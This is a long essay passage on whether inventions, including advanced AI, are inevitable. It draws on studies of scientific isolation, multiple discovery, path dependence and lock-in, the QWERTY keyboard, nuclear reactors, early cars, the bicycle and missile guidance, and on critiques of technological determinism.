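Twice in the twentieth century, politics cut large groups of scientists off from each other for years. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the first split, which began in 1914 when the First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but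 only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers. The boycott weakened over time and formally ended in 1926.

Scientists on each side largely stopped citing the other side's recent work, with the share of such citations falling by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations of the other side's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so spite doesn't seem to explain the drop. Iaria and colleagues also used software to compare paper titles, treating two titles as similar if their words tend to occur in the same contexts. Similarity to titles from the other side fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to titles from home. Similarity to titles from friendly foreign countries did not change significantly.

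In the summer of 1914, scientists on both sides of the First World War had been reading much the same literature. If that literature had determined what came next, their research should have stayed similar, but judging by the titles of their papers, it diverged. Titles are a rough guide, though, because they show only which topics people worked on. The two sides could have diverged on most topics and still both made the few discoveries that mattered most.

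The effect on output is stronger evidence. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the enemy camp. After 1914 their output fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists, who had relied on leading research from home. Scientists who had depended heavily on the enemy's best work also produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination and coined fewer of the new terms that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues checked obituaries and found that these scientists had not died at a higher rate than others.

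American biochemists produced considerably less after losing access to the German journals. The loss would have had little effect if people at home could quickly have supplied the missing results, so the missing work had no full substitute for at least some years. This is some of the best evidence against high replaceability over short periods, but it is indirect. Iaria and colleagues measured what scientists produced without the foreign discoveries, and did not check which of those discoveries someone at home made again.

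The separation of Soviet and American mathematics lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* how the two developed apart after 1922. In 1936 the Soviet press accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of, among other things, saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on Soviet mathematicians published almost exclusively in Soviet journals and in Russian. The authorities opened letters from abroad and in some periods could imprison people for breaking the rules on foreign contact.

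By the late 1980s the two countries had very different specialities. Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. In statistics they published only 0.06. Borjas and Doran attribute most of the divergence to who happened to start what. Andrey Kolmogorov founded a school in Moscow that attracted brilliant students such as Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did far less work in the fields that the two men opened up. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed key ideas in the topology of manifolds, the study of curved spaces that look flat up close. Nobody in the Soviet Union replicated the research that followed. (Accidents of this kind were not the whole story. Soviet mathematicians had less money for computers, and statistics was politically dangerous because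 it meant handling sensitive data.)

When Soviet mathematicians began to visit and emigrate around 1990, Americans learned things they had not found for themselves. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had asked everyone in America who might have known how to solve it, but Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems. The share of Americans' citations going to old Soviet papers also rose 40% above its earlier trend.

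The isolation was never complete, and in one case it seems to have produced a multiple discovery. In January 1962 NASA announced that Explorer XII, a satellite launched the previous August, had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and reports of it had been available in English translation since 1960. If the Soviet scientists had never looked, the belt would have been found only about two years later. But both countries were sending instruments into space, and anyone who sent them to the right region could find the belt. Diaconis's problem required ideas that people in only one of the two countries had.

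It is hard to say how much of Soviet mathematics had an American substitute. Clancy notes that if the low rates of multiple discovery applied equally to all ideas, and the isolation had been complete, most Soviet discoveries should have been new to Americans. Yet Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. Americans in the fields that overlapped most with Soviet work published less, and the émigrés' papers roughly made up the difference.

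One possible explanation is that Americans already had their own versions of the most important Soviet results. But Borjas and Doran attribute the pattern to competition for a limited number of jobs and journal pages, which could have held down the total even if every Soviet theorem had been new. Clancy suggests a more direct test, which is to take the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not reached the outside world and count how many had an equivalent there. Until someone does this, the evidence from mathematics shows that gaps of decades happen, but not how often they happen for the most important results.

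### Why important problems have more rivals

People look hardest where they expect the largest reward. The best evidence is still Hill and Stein's finding that more promising proteins attracted more teams. Clancy collects several other findings that agree. Papers on proteins that more than one team had worked out averaged 26 citations in the next five years, against 17 for proteins that only one team had. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to report that someone had anticipated them, even after allowing for how many papers they had published.

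The patent evidence is less convincing. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to cite valuable patents than other patents when rejecting later applications. They judged value by measures such as whether the owner kept paying the renewal fees. But valuable patents also attract imitators, so some of the later applicants may have copied the invention rather than made it independently.

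Scientists behave as if they had rivals. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's more plausible arguments was that researchers would not care so much about being first unless someone else would otherwise have made their discoveries. This concern is evidence of what researchers believe, and they know their own fields well. But they could overestimate how close their rivals are, and those who feel the most pressure are probably working on the most popular problems.

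Clancy concludes that if we erased one inventor from history, the big ideas in science and technology would probably still arrive, but many of the details would not. This is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and it explains how a typical paper can have a replaceability of less than half over 20 years even though famous inventions often have several inventors. Advanced AI belongs with the big ideas, since people have seen its importance well in advance, but this alone doesn't show that any particular developer is replaceable.

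The case that someone else would have made the invention is weakest for ideas that turn out to be important but did not look it beforehand. Few people pursue such ideas, so if one person gives up, it may be a very long time before someone else succeeds. The wartime evidence fits this worry, because some of the most valuable work was apparently also hard to replace. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research from the enemy camp saw their output fall at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Iaria and colleagues identified the best research by counting citations up to the present day, so they were measuring importance in hindsight.

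Potter is less worried about such ideas. His list includes inventions and discoveries whose importance people recognised only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples was still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate a separate rate for these cases.

Even a big idea may take a different form if someone else has it. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each worked on the limits of what a mechanical procedure can prove. Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus, and Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Li and colleagues remark that science would still have advanced if Church's framework had dominated. That is probably right, and it means the theorem would have been proved without Turing, but it doesn't show that anyone else would have thought of his machine.

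### If all the rivals stop

In each of these calculations, one person stops and everyone else continues. Clancy's 10% is the yearly chance that one of the others succeeds, and in Price's orchard 999 men still reach for apples.

Suppose instead that ten teams are working on an invention, and each has a 5% chance of success in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 40%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 37%, so that team can fairly say that its decision made little difference. Each of the other nine could say the same. But if five teams give up, the chance falls to 23%, and if all ten do, it falls to zero unless another team is working on the invention.

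A historian who studied this field would find many multiples and would be right to call each team highly replaceable. But the historian could not tell from them whether an eleventh team was ready to step in, or how good it was, because all the evidence would come from years when the ten teams were trying.

Merton recognised that the inevitability of a discovery depends on having enough investigators working on the problem, as well as the necessary knowledge and tools. Both conditions usually still hold when one investigator leaves. If all of them leave together, Merton's account no longer implies that anyone will make the discovery, even though the knowledge and tools remain.

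## Does technology develop in a fixed order, or do early accidents set its course?

Merton's account requires knowledge and tools as well as investigators. Barnett and colleagues claim that this knowledge and these tools build up along a tech tree, in much the same order everywhere, with each invention appearing soon after its prerequisites. The opposing view is that accidents push technology onto one of several possible paths, which later generations find hard to leave.

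### Heilbroner's sequence

The classic case for a fixed order is the economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). Heilbroner believed that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". In his view, the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because it was the next stage, and no society can reach nuclear power until it has been through the age of electricity.

He offered three pieces of evidence. People often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests they are working along a shared frontier of knowledge. Technology also makes no sudden leaps, so historians don't find anyone trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead. This last piece is the weakest, since scientists' willingness to make predictions doesn't show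 that the predictions are accurate.

Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question and said that his evidence fell well short of proof. His deeper argument is that inventors are limited by what people know and what they can make. An engineer who understands steam still can't build a useful engine without large iron cylinders that fit their pistons, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting that fit. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in antiquity, but it remained a toy because no metalworking industry could turn it into a source of cheap power. A new machine also needs parts and materials from many other industries. Supplying them takes specialised firms and a lot of capital, which societies accumulate slowly.

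These constraints are real, but they don't imply a single avenue. They show that some inventions must come before others, which still leaves room for a great many orders. Suppose two lines of technology have ten steps each. Every step needs the one before it in its own line, but neither line needs the other. The number of ways to interleave the twenty steps without ever skipping a prerequisite is

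20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

As an example of a fixed order, Heilbroner held that a society must master steam before it can build hydroelectric plants. But a hydroelectric plant needs a water turbine and a generator, not a steam engine. It does need precise metalworking, which steam engines did much to advance, though some other machine might have done the same.

Étienne Fortier-Dubois has tried to draw the real technology tree, which he describes in the magazine Asterisk. It has over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and more than 1,700 links between them. Every link runs from an earlier technology to a later one, so the tree is a directed acyclic graph, in which no chain of links loops back on itself. But the links record the route inventors took, and they could sometimes have taken another. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of the Colt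 revolver for a camera that photographed Venus crossing the sun. Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera. Yet a society doesn't have to invent the revolver before it can have cinema. Fortier-Dubois also warns that the tree can't be used to predict the next big technology.

Heilbroner hedged his claim more than most people who now make it. He wrote that technology follows a fixed sequence only in societies interested in developing the technology of production. Many have not been, and he admitted that scholars knew very little about why. He also thought society helps to choose the direction of advance. For example, French and then English manufacturers independently introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not catch on in either country. It succeeded in the United States, mainly because the government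 supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guilds to oppose it.

He then described technological determinism as a problem of one historical period, in which markets had freed technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967. His determinism therefore applies only when societies want a technology and nobody can stop it, so it does not support the agreement version of the inevitability claim.

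### Civilisations that developed apart

The Maya had a zero but no iron tools, while the Romans had iron and concrete but no zero in their numerals. If technology developed in a fixed order, the society further along should have had everything the other had. Barnett and colleagues' list of resemblances between the Aztecs and the Spanish is accurate, but it can't be used to test for a fixed order because it leaves out whatever one side had and the other lacked.

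The wheel is the best-known example. Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently, and people in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figurines. But as Macmillan's textbook chapter *Trade and Technology* points out, no society in Mesoamerica or the Andes used wheeled transport before 1492. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago adds that the Maya had no carts even though they built raised roads paved with lime cement, one of them over sixty miles long.

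The usual explanation for Mesoamerica's lack of carts is that it had no horses or oxen to pull them. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, isn't convinced, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The llamas are a poor example, since Inca roads through the mountains included long flights of steps. The wheelbarrow is a better example, but it also shows how easily people overlook such inventions, since Europeans had used carts for thousands of years and seem to have made little use of wheelbarrows before about 1200.

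Societies can also lose technologies. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and Drago notes that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Societies can do without some other inventions that look like milestones. Fortier-Dubois counts only three or four independent inventions of writing, and the Native American city of Cahokia, near what is now St Louis, had a large, hierarchical society without it.

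One response is that premodern societies don't count. In a later essay, Heilbroner argued that capitalism works like an "economic force field", which makes the path of technology much easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. In *No True Scotland*, an essay on the newsletter criticalmaas, Maas replies that excluding every society that took another path makes the theory impossible to refute. Historians also disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Cheap coal, a large population, printing and a culture of improvement are all candidates, so it's hard to say which earlier societies were on the way to it and which had reached a dead end.

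Heilbroner is probably right about incentives. A company that can make money from an invention will look for it harder than a Maya road builder would have. But modern societies read each other's journals and buy each other's machines, so when they end up with the same technologies, they may have copied them. The societies that were most independent of each other were the least like ours. No comparison of civilisations can avoid this problem, so the evidence for convergence is weaker than the Aztec example makes it look.

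### Long waits

The flying shuttle is a counterexample to Barnett and colleagues' further claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. For thousands of years, weavers had passed the shuttle between the threads by hand. In 1733 John Kay, an English inventor, patented a shuttle that shot along a track when the weaver jerked a cord, so that one person could weave faster and make cloth wider than their own reach. Kay needed only wood, cord and a little metal. The invention didn't depend on a new scientific discovery, and there was already demand for it because weaving was an enormous industry.

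The hourglass was also late. It works on the same principle as the water clock, which the Egyptians had at least 3,500 years ago, and it needs blown glass, which is about 2,000 years old. But the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europeans had been building mechanical clocks, which are far more complicated, for several decades.

The maser, the forerunner of the laser, amplifies microwaves by making excited molecules release their energy in step. Albert Einstein described the underlying effect in 1917, and the historian Joan Bromberg found that the other ingredients had also been around for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Townes's group had a maser working in 1954, and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the idea independently in the Soviet Union at about the same time. The maser was therefore invented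 independently by two groups long after it became possible, so simultaneous invention is not evidence of prompt invention. A more recent change may have set both groups to work. Wartime radar, for example, had given many physicists experience with microwaves. But any delay can be explained away like this if prerequisites can be added afterwards.

Potter tried to measure such delays in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes at length. He asked the AI model Claude to estimate when people could first have made each of 166 major inventions. It gave two dates for each, the earliest at which the invention was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward. The results were:

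| | Share of inventions |
|---|---|
| Made within 50 years of the plausible date | 64% |
| Made within 50 years of the straightforward date | 90% |
| Average gap of more than 100 years | 18% |

For eight inventions the gap was more than 1,000 years. Some of these long waits are understandable because there was little need for the invention earlier. An early version of the bicycle would have been possible in antiquity but not much use, and few people needed a safety brake for lifts before there were powered lifts. Other inventions, such as the safety pin, seem to have been useful all along, but nobody thought of them.

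The waits have also become shorter. All 60 inventions on Potter's list since 1900 came within 50 years of the straightforward date, and three quarters came within ten. Electronic inventions had the shortest waits and medical ones the longest. Potter says these are an AI's best guesses, though he thinks most of them are good. His list stops at 1970 and leaves out nulltons, so it omits the longest waits, those that had not ended.

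With those reservations, Potter's figures support a moderate version of Barnett and colleagues' claim. In modern times, most major inventions have arrived within a few decades of becoming possible. That delay is short compared with the hourglass's, but very long when the question is whether advanced AI will arrive in the 2030s.

### How an accident can last

*Path dependence* means that later outcomes depend on early events, including accidental ones. *Lock-in* occurs when a design's early lead makes it hard to replace, even with a better one. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how both can happen when everyone makes sensible choices.

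*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. They don't mind which side they use, but they would like to use the same one as everybody else. At first they drive on both. Then one side happens to get ahead, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, and everyone else switches to it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and the winning side need not be the better one.

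His formal model has two new technologies, A and B, and two types of buyer. One type has a natural preference for A and the other for B. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and either technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This might be because engineers learn from using it, or because users benefit from each other. (A railway gauge, to take an example from the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, is worth more to a railway if the connecting lines use it too.) Suppose *x* people have already chosen A and *y* have chosen B. For a buyer who naturally prefers B, the two are worth

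A: *a* + *sx*

B: *b* + *sy*

where *b* is greater than *a*, and *s* is the value that each earlier adopter adds. This buyer will choose A anyway once

*x* − *y* > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

If buyers who prefer B value that preference at 10, and each adopter adds 1 to a technology's value, A needs a lead of more than 10 adopters to win them over. The same holds in reverse for buyers who prefer A. Until one technology has that lead, each new buyer is equally likely to widen or narrow the gap. The lead eventually reaches 11, after 121 buyers on average, and from then on everybody chooses the same technology. If the technologies instead became less valuable with each adoption, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out, a lead would tend to shrink and the two would share the market.

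A worse technology can become locked in without any accident. Suppose all buyers are alike, and A is worth 10 to the first of them while B is worth 6. Each adoption of A raises its value by 1, while each adoption of B would raise its value by 3. After three adoptions B would be the better technology, but no buyer has a reason to choose it first, so everyone keeps buying A. Arthur adds in the published version of the paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that ordinary taxes and subsidies won't easily undo such a result.

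An urn gives a simpler picture of the same process, and *History Matters*, a guide for economics teachers, sets one up in a spreadsheet. Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn now holds two reds and a blue, and the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after *n* draws the chance of having drawn exactly *k* reds is

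*P*(*k*) = 1 / (*n* + 1)

for every *k* from 0 to *n*. After 100 draws, 3 reds are exactly as likely as 50. Yet within any one urn the proportion soon settles down. The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who watched only the later draws would see a stable proportion and might suppose that there was a deep reason for it.

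This simple urn produces lasting differences but not monopolies, because the share of red can settle anywhere. In a doctoral thesis on such urns, Gottfried describes how monopoly appears once the feedback is more than proportional. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour were proportional to the square of its number of balls, two reds and one blue would give a 4/5 chance of drawing red next, and eventually every draw would be the same colour. When the feedback is less than proportional, the effects of early accidents fade. Whether accidents matter for a real technology therefore depends on how strongly its past success increases its future success, which can't be determined from a model alone.

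### Three disputed cases

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the standard keyboard layout the textbook example of lock-in. Typewriter makers settled on QWERTY in the 1870s. According to AcaWiki's summary, Paul David argued that touch typing then locked it in over better layouts such as August Dvorak's. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists knew. David cited wartime US Navy tests as showing that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard soon paid for itself.

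The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis looked into those tests and found that they were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. A more careful government test in 1956 found no good reason to switch. In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) they distinguish a mild form of path dependence, which says only that some things are durable, from the strong claim that markets get stuck with choices that no longer make sense. They accept the mild form, but think it is not news. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked for the strong form in laboratory markets and found no case of it. In a passage quoted by Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they conclude that such lock-in is more a theorist's worry than a problem in actual markets. (Their subjects had not spent years learning to use one of the products, however, which is what makes a keyboard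 hard to give up.)

The critics have the stronger case that QWERTY is not a costly mistake, but that doesn't mean the layout was inevitable. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that it was close to the best available solution in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem, and the layout remained after the problem went away. Several people in England and America invented typewriters at about the same time, so the machine would almost certainly have existed without any one of them, but its top row of letters owes a great deal to the circumstances of the 1870s.

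Nuclear reactors are a better case for the strong claim, because the decisions were larger and the rival designs more different. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traces how reactors cooled by ordinary water, known as light water, came to dominate. In the early 1950s engineers were considering many designs, including some that used heavy water and others that used gas and graphite. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, partly because light-water reactors are compact. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to the navy's team, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. American manufacturers sold more plants at a loss to build the market, and each plant added to the experience with light water. France gave up its own gas-cooled design for light water in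 1969.

A submarine's reactor has to be small and a power station's doesn't, so the navy's choice of light water is a poor reason to expect it to be the best design for generating electricity. Cowan argues that it may well not have been. Canada and Britain held out with other designs. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well and sold abroad, while Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget. Neither result shows what heavy water or gas could have achieved with as much money and practice as light water received. Once one design dominates, there is very little evidence about how good the others would have become.

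The navy's decision was a deliberate choice made for some other purpose, but it still counts as an "accident" in Arthur's sense. He defines a "small event" as one that lies outside the observer's model, so it need not be random like a coin toss. A few officials in Washington could have predicted the outcome, but somebody who knew only the costs of generating electricity could not have.

Early cars are the weakest of the three cases for path dependence. Steam, electric and petrol cars competed in the 1890s, and in 1900 American factories made more steam cars and more electric cars than petrol ones. One explanation for the electric car's defeat is that buyers came to see it as a car for women, because it needed no hand crank and suited short trips, so men bought petrol cars. Gietelink Oldenziel, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this explanation relies on too many weak effects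 in sequence, and that batteries are the more likely reason. Their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

Physics supports the view that batteries held back the early electric car. A kilogram of petrol held several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of the lead batteries of 1900, and petrol kept a large advantage even in a very inefficient engine. Batteries might have improved sooner if electric cars had won, as a defender of path dependence could argue, but Edison spent about a decade on a better car battery and did not come close to closing the gap. Lithium-ion batteries depended on chemistry from the 1970s and 1980s. The electric car returned once it had a battery good enough to compete, as one would expect if physical limits had held it back.

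### Whether, when and in what form

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life ran again, it would turn out radically different. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology. His case that technology's course depends on accidents begins with the number of possible inventions, since most inventions combine things that already exist. One hundred components can make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three, and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Inventors have tried very few of the possible combinations, rather haphazardly, and the ones that get an early lead tend to keep it.

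But only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations may be useful. The regularities of nature are the same for everyone, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Unlike evolution, human inventors can also look ahead. Clancy concludes that path dependence is strong but has limits. People can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies a lot, but the major paradigms will tend to show up eventually "in one way or another". The disputed cases fit this conclusion well, since the typewriter, the nuclear power station and the car would very likely have arrived anyway, and the dispute is about which kind.

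Some critics of Barnett and colleagues reject even that much convergence. They argue that a few people and a few moments have outsized effects, and that small delays and choices compound until histories that started out alike have little in common. Movable type shows how much can depend on circumstances. Bi Sheng invented it in China around 1040, four centuries before Gutenberg. It transformed printing in Europe, but in China, where printers needed thousands of different characters, it never displaced carved wooden blocks. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies to these critics that automation is inevitable anyway, and that this inevitability is not what limits human agency.

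Delays compound only when they fall along the slowest chain of necessary steps. Suppose an invention needs two lines of work, one of which would be finished in 1950 and the other in 1980. A twenty-year delay to the first makes no difference, because the invention has to wait for the second. The same delay to the second postpones the invention to 2000, unless somebody finds a way around the missing step. Most small setbacks fall outside the slowest chain, but a nuclear war would set back every line of work at once. Compounding is a good reason to distrust precise dates for a distant technology, but a weaker reason to think that the technology will never come.

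Kevin Kelly writes on his blog, The Technium, that an invention can be inevitable in two senses, that someone will build it once or that people will widely adopt it. He thinks almost anything is inevitable in the first sense, because sooner or later some "mad tinkerer" will put together a jetpack. But tinkerers are a reason to expect only the inventions they can afford to build. The companies closest to advanced AI are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, which no hobbyist will match soon. If advanced AI stays expensive, whether it gets built will depend on whether large organisations still want it and are allowed to build it. Kelly's argument will apply much better if advanced AI becomes cheap.

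Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* is far less determinist about the form inventions take than its title suggests. It argues that the incandescent light bulb was bound to appear, and cites historians who list 23 people who invented one before Edison. But Edison's particular bulb, with its filament of carbonised bamboo, was not inevitable. Kelly's most interesting example is the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will keep going. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each derived it in secret. They were less independent than they seem, because they had all started from the same published discovery of fission, but it is still remarkable that six teams derived the same formula.

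The six versions differed in notation, assumptions and emphasis. Four of the teams treated the formula as mere theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of them went on to make the bomb. If advanced AI follows the same pattern, several groups would arrive at the general idea, but what each did with it would depend on further choices. To get from the tech tree to the claim that advanced AI is inevitable in its present form, one would have to show that every group, not just one, would have reached very large neural networks working as general-purpose agents.

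## What did the critics of technological determinism show?

The six wartime teams that derived the four-factor formula made different choices about what to do with it. Sociologists and historians in science and technology studies (STS) examine choices of this kind, and most people in the field reject technological determinism. For *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe searched three leading STS journals for the phrase "technological determinism" and took the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest in each. He thinks the phrase is mostly a critic's term, used to dismiss certain theories and findings. He also thinks that the critics and the people they criticized rarely argued with each other directly, because they were asking different questions.

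### What the word means

Determinists make claims about how technology develops and how it affects society, and critics often attack both at once. The claim that advanced AI is inevitable is only about how technology develops, so it could be true even if AI's effects on society aren't predetermined.

The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguish hard from soft determinism in their edited collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). Hard determinists think that technology itself has the power to change society. Soft determinists think it does so only as one part of an economic, political and cultural setting. A hard determinist might think that the steam engine created industrial capitalism, and a soft determinist would add that it did so in Britain because of British coal, wages and property law. By this standard, Barnett and colleagues' argument is softer than it sounds.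 They expect somebody to build autonomous agents because agents are worth much more than tools, but that is a reason to build them only where people are free to sell them.

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, found that writers use "technological determinism" for three different ideas:

- On the *normative* reading, technology seems to run by itself because people have put efficiency and productivity ahead of their other values.
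- On the *nomological* reading (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want.
- On the *unintended consequences* reading, nobody can foresee what a technology will do, so nobody controls the result.

Bimber argued that only the nomological reading counts as technological determinism, because people who put efficiency first could change their priorities, and a future that nobody can foresee may still be avoidable. Most of those who call advanced AI inevitable seem to rely on the normative reading, since they point to profit and national power. If so, their conclusion holds only as long as people want those things more than they want to avoid the risks.

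### Why the field turned against determinism

The critics were responding to writers of the 1960s and 1970s such as the American historian Lewis Mumford, who wrote about "the Machine" as if it were driving society, and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who argued that people choose only what technical efficiency requires. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that a later generation of critics studied the history in detail and found people with interests and ideas making decisions, rather than a Machine driving events. They also objected on moral grounds, because anyone who says that a harmful technology was coming anyway has an excuse for building it.

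Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, faults some of the older scholarship for explaining historical change by a single cause and for treating technology as something that comes from outside society. Critics in the 1980s set out to study how society affects technology.

The critics took their method from the sociology of science. David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, had proposed that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, physicists came to believe in X-rays, which are real, and some also believed for a while in N-rays, which a French physicist reported in 1903 but which didn't exist. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist can't explain the first belief by saying that X-rays are real and the second by wishful thinking. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, applied the rule to machines.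 On their view, the *social construction of technology*, a historian can't explain a design's success just by saying that it worked, because different groups had different ideas of what "working" meant.

This is a useful rule for research because it stops historians from treating every losing design as a silly mistake, but it goes too far as a claim about causes. In 1904 an American visitor secretly removed a prism from the N-ray apparatus, and the French experimenters kept reporting the rays. Physicists lost interest soon afterwards, partly because the rays did not exist.

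### The bicycle

In the 1870s and 1880s the standard bicycle was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel. At 60 turns a minute, a 40-inch wheel goes about 7 miles an hour and a 56-inch wheel goes 10, so riders who wanted speed wanted the largest wheel their legs were long enough to pedal. But they sat high up, almost over that wheel, and a large stone in the road could throw them over the handlebars.

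Pinch and Bijker argue that different groups understood the same high-wheeled bicycle, the Ordinary, differently. Young men "of means and nerve" saw it as fast and daring, and makers built versions with bigger wheels for them. Women and older men saw it as dangerous, so other makers lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Pinch and Bijker call this *interpretative flexibility*, meaning that people disagree so much about what a machine is for that designers develop it in several directions at once.

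Henry Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 and the safer versions of the high-wheeler were all serious rivals at the time. Some of the safer high-wheelers went into commercial production, while the Bicyclette was a commercial failure. In hindsight, the safer high-wheelers look like curiosities, and it is easy to see the Bicyclette as the next step because it had a fairly low front wheel and a chain driving the back one.

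John Dunlop promoted the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which was worse on small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high wheels didn't think vibration was a problem, many engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads, and the public laughed at how it looked. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, and it beat every rival on the track. Soon no serious racer would use anything else. Racers adopted the tyre to go faster, not because they had come to share Dunlop's view of vibration. Pinch and Bijker call the end of a dispute like this *closure*. By 1898 people took it for granted that a "safety bicycle" had low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

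Pinch and Bijker add that the dispute didn't have to end this way, since a race track is an odd test for a machine that people ride on ordinary roads. That's true, but the tyres also had to be faster, or racers would have gone on laughing at them. Physics also helps to explain why low wheels won. A chain and gears can turn a 28-inch wheel twice for every turn of the pedals, which covers as much ground as one turn of a 56-inch wheel. Makers could offer speed and safety in the same machine, and groups that had wanted different bicycles could buy much the same one.

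The bicycle could still have looked different. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure used a recumbent, a bicycle that the rider pedals while lying back, to break the record for the distance ridden in an hour. The next year the sport's governing body adopted a definition of a bicycle that kept recumbents out of its races, and upright bicycles have dominated ever since. Upright designs kept changing too, and Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, uses the mountain bike to question Pinch and Bijker's idea that an artefact stabilises.

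The bicycle's history is evidence against the present-form version of the inevitability claim, but it hardly bears on the eventual version. Almost every group involved wanted some kind of cycle. The exception was the "anti-cyclists", who jeered at riders, threw stones and pushed sticks into their wheels. They would have preferred no bicycles at all but had no power to get their way, and a study of a machine that succeeded can't show what it would have taken for them to win.

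### Missile guidance

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined a harder case in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The first American intercontinental missiles, from around 1960, would typically have missed their targets by a mile or more. By the late 1980s, the MX missile could land within about 100 metres of its target. This looks like the natural progress of a technology as engineers learn more and parts get better.

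These missiles used inertial guidance, which needs no outside signals. Gyroscopes track which way the missile is pointing, and other instruments measure its acceleration. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get the speed, then adds up the speed to get the position. Small instrument errors therefore build up into larger position errors during the flight, and making the instruments more accurate takes years of expensive work.

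MacKenzie found that this work depended on organisations that wanted accuracy and would pay for it. A nuclear missile needs precision to destroy an enemy missile in a hardened silo, but not to destroy a city. Against a silo, halving the miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. The US Air Force wanted to be able to attack silos. The navy at first wanted its submarines to deter an attack by threatening cities, and the office in charge of its missiles resisted demands for accuracy that might have delayed the missiles. They became precise enough to threaten silos only after officials in Washington pushed for it in the 1970s.

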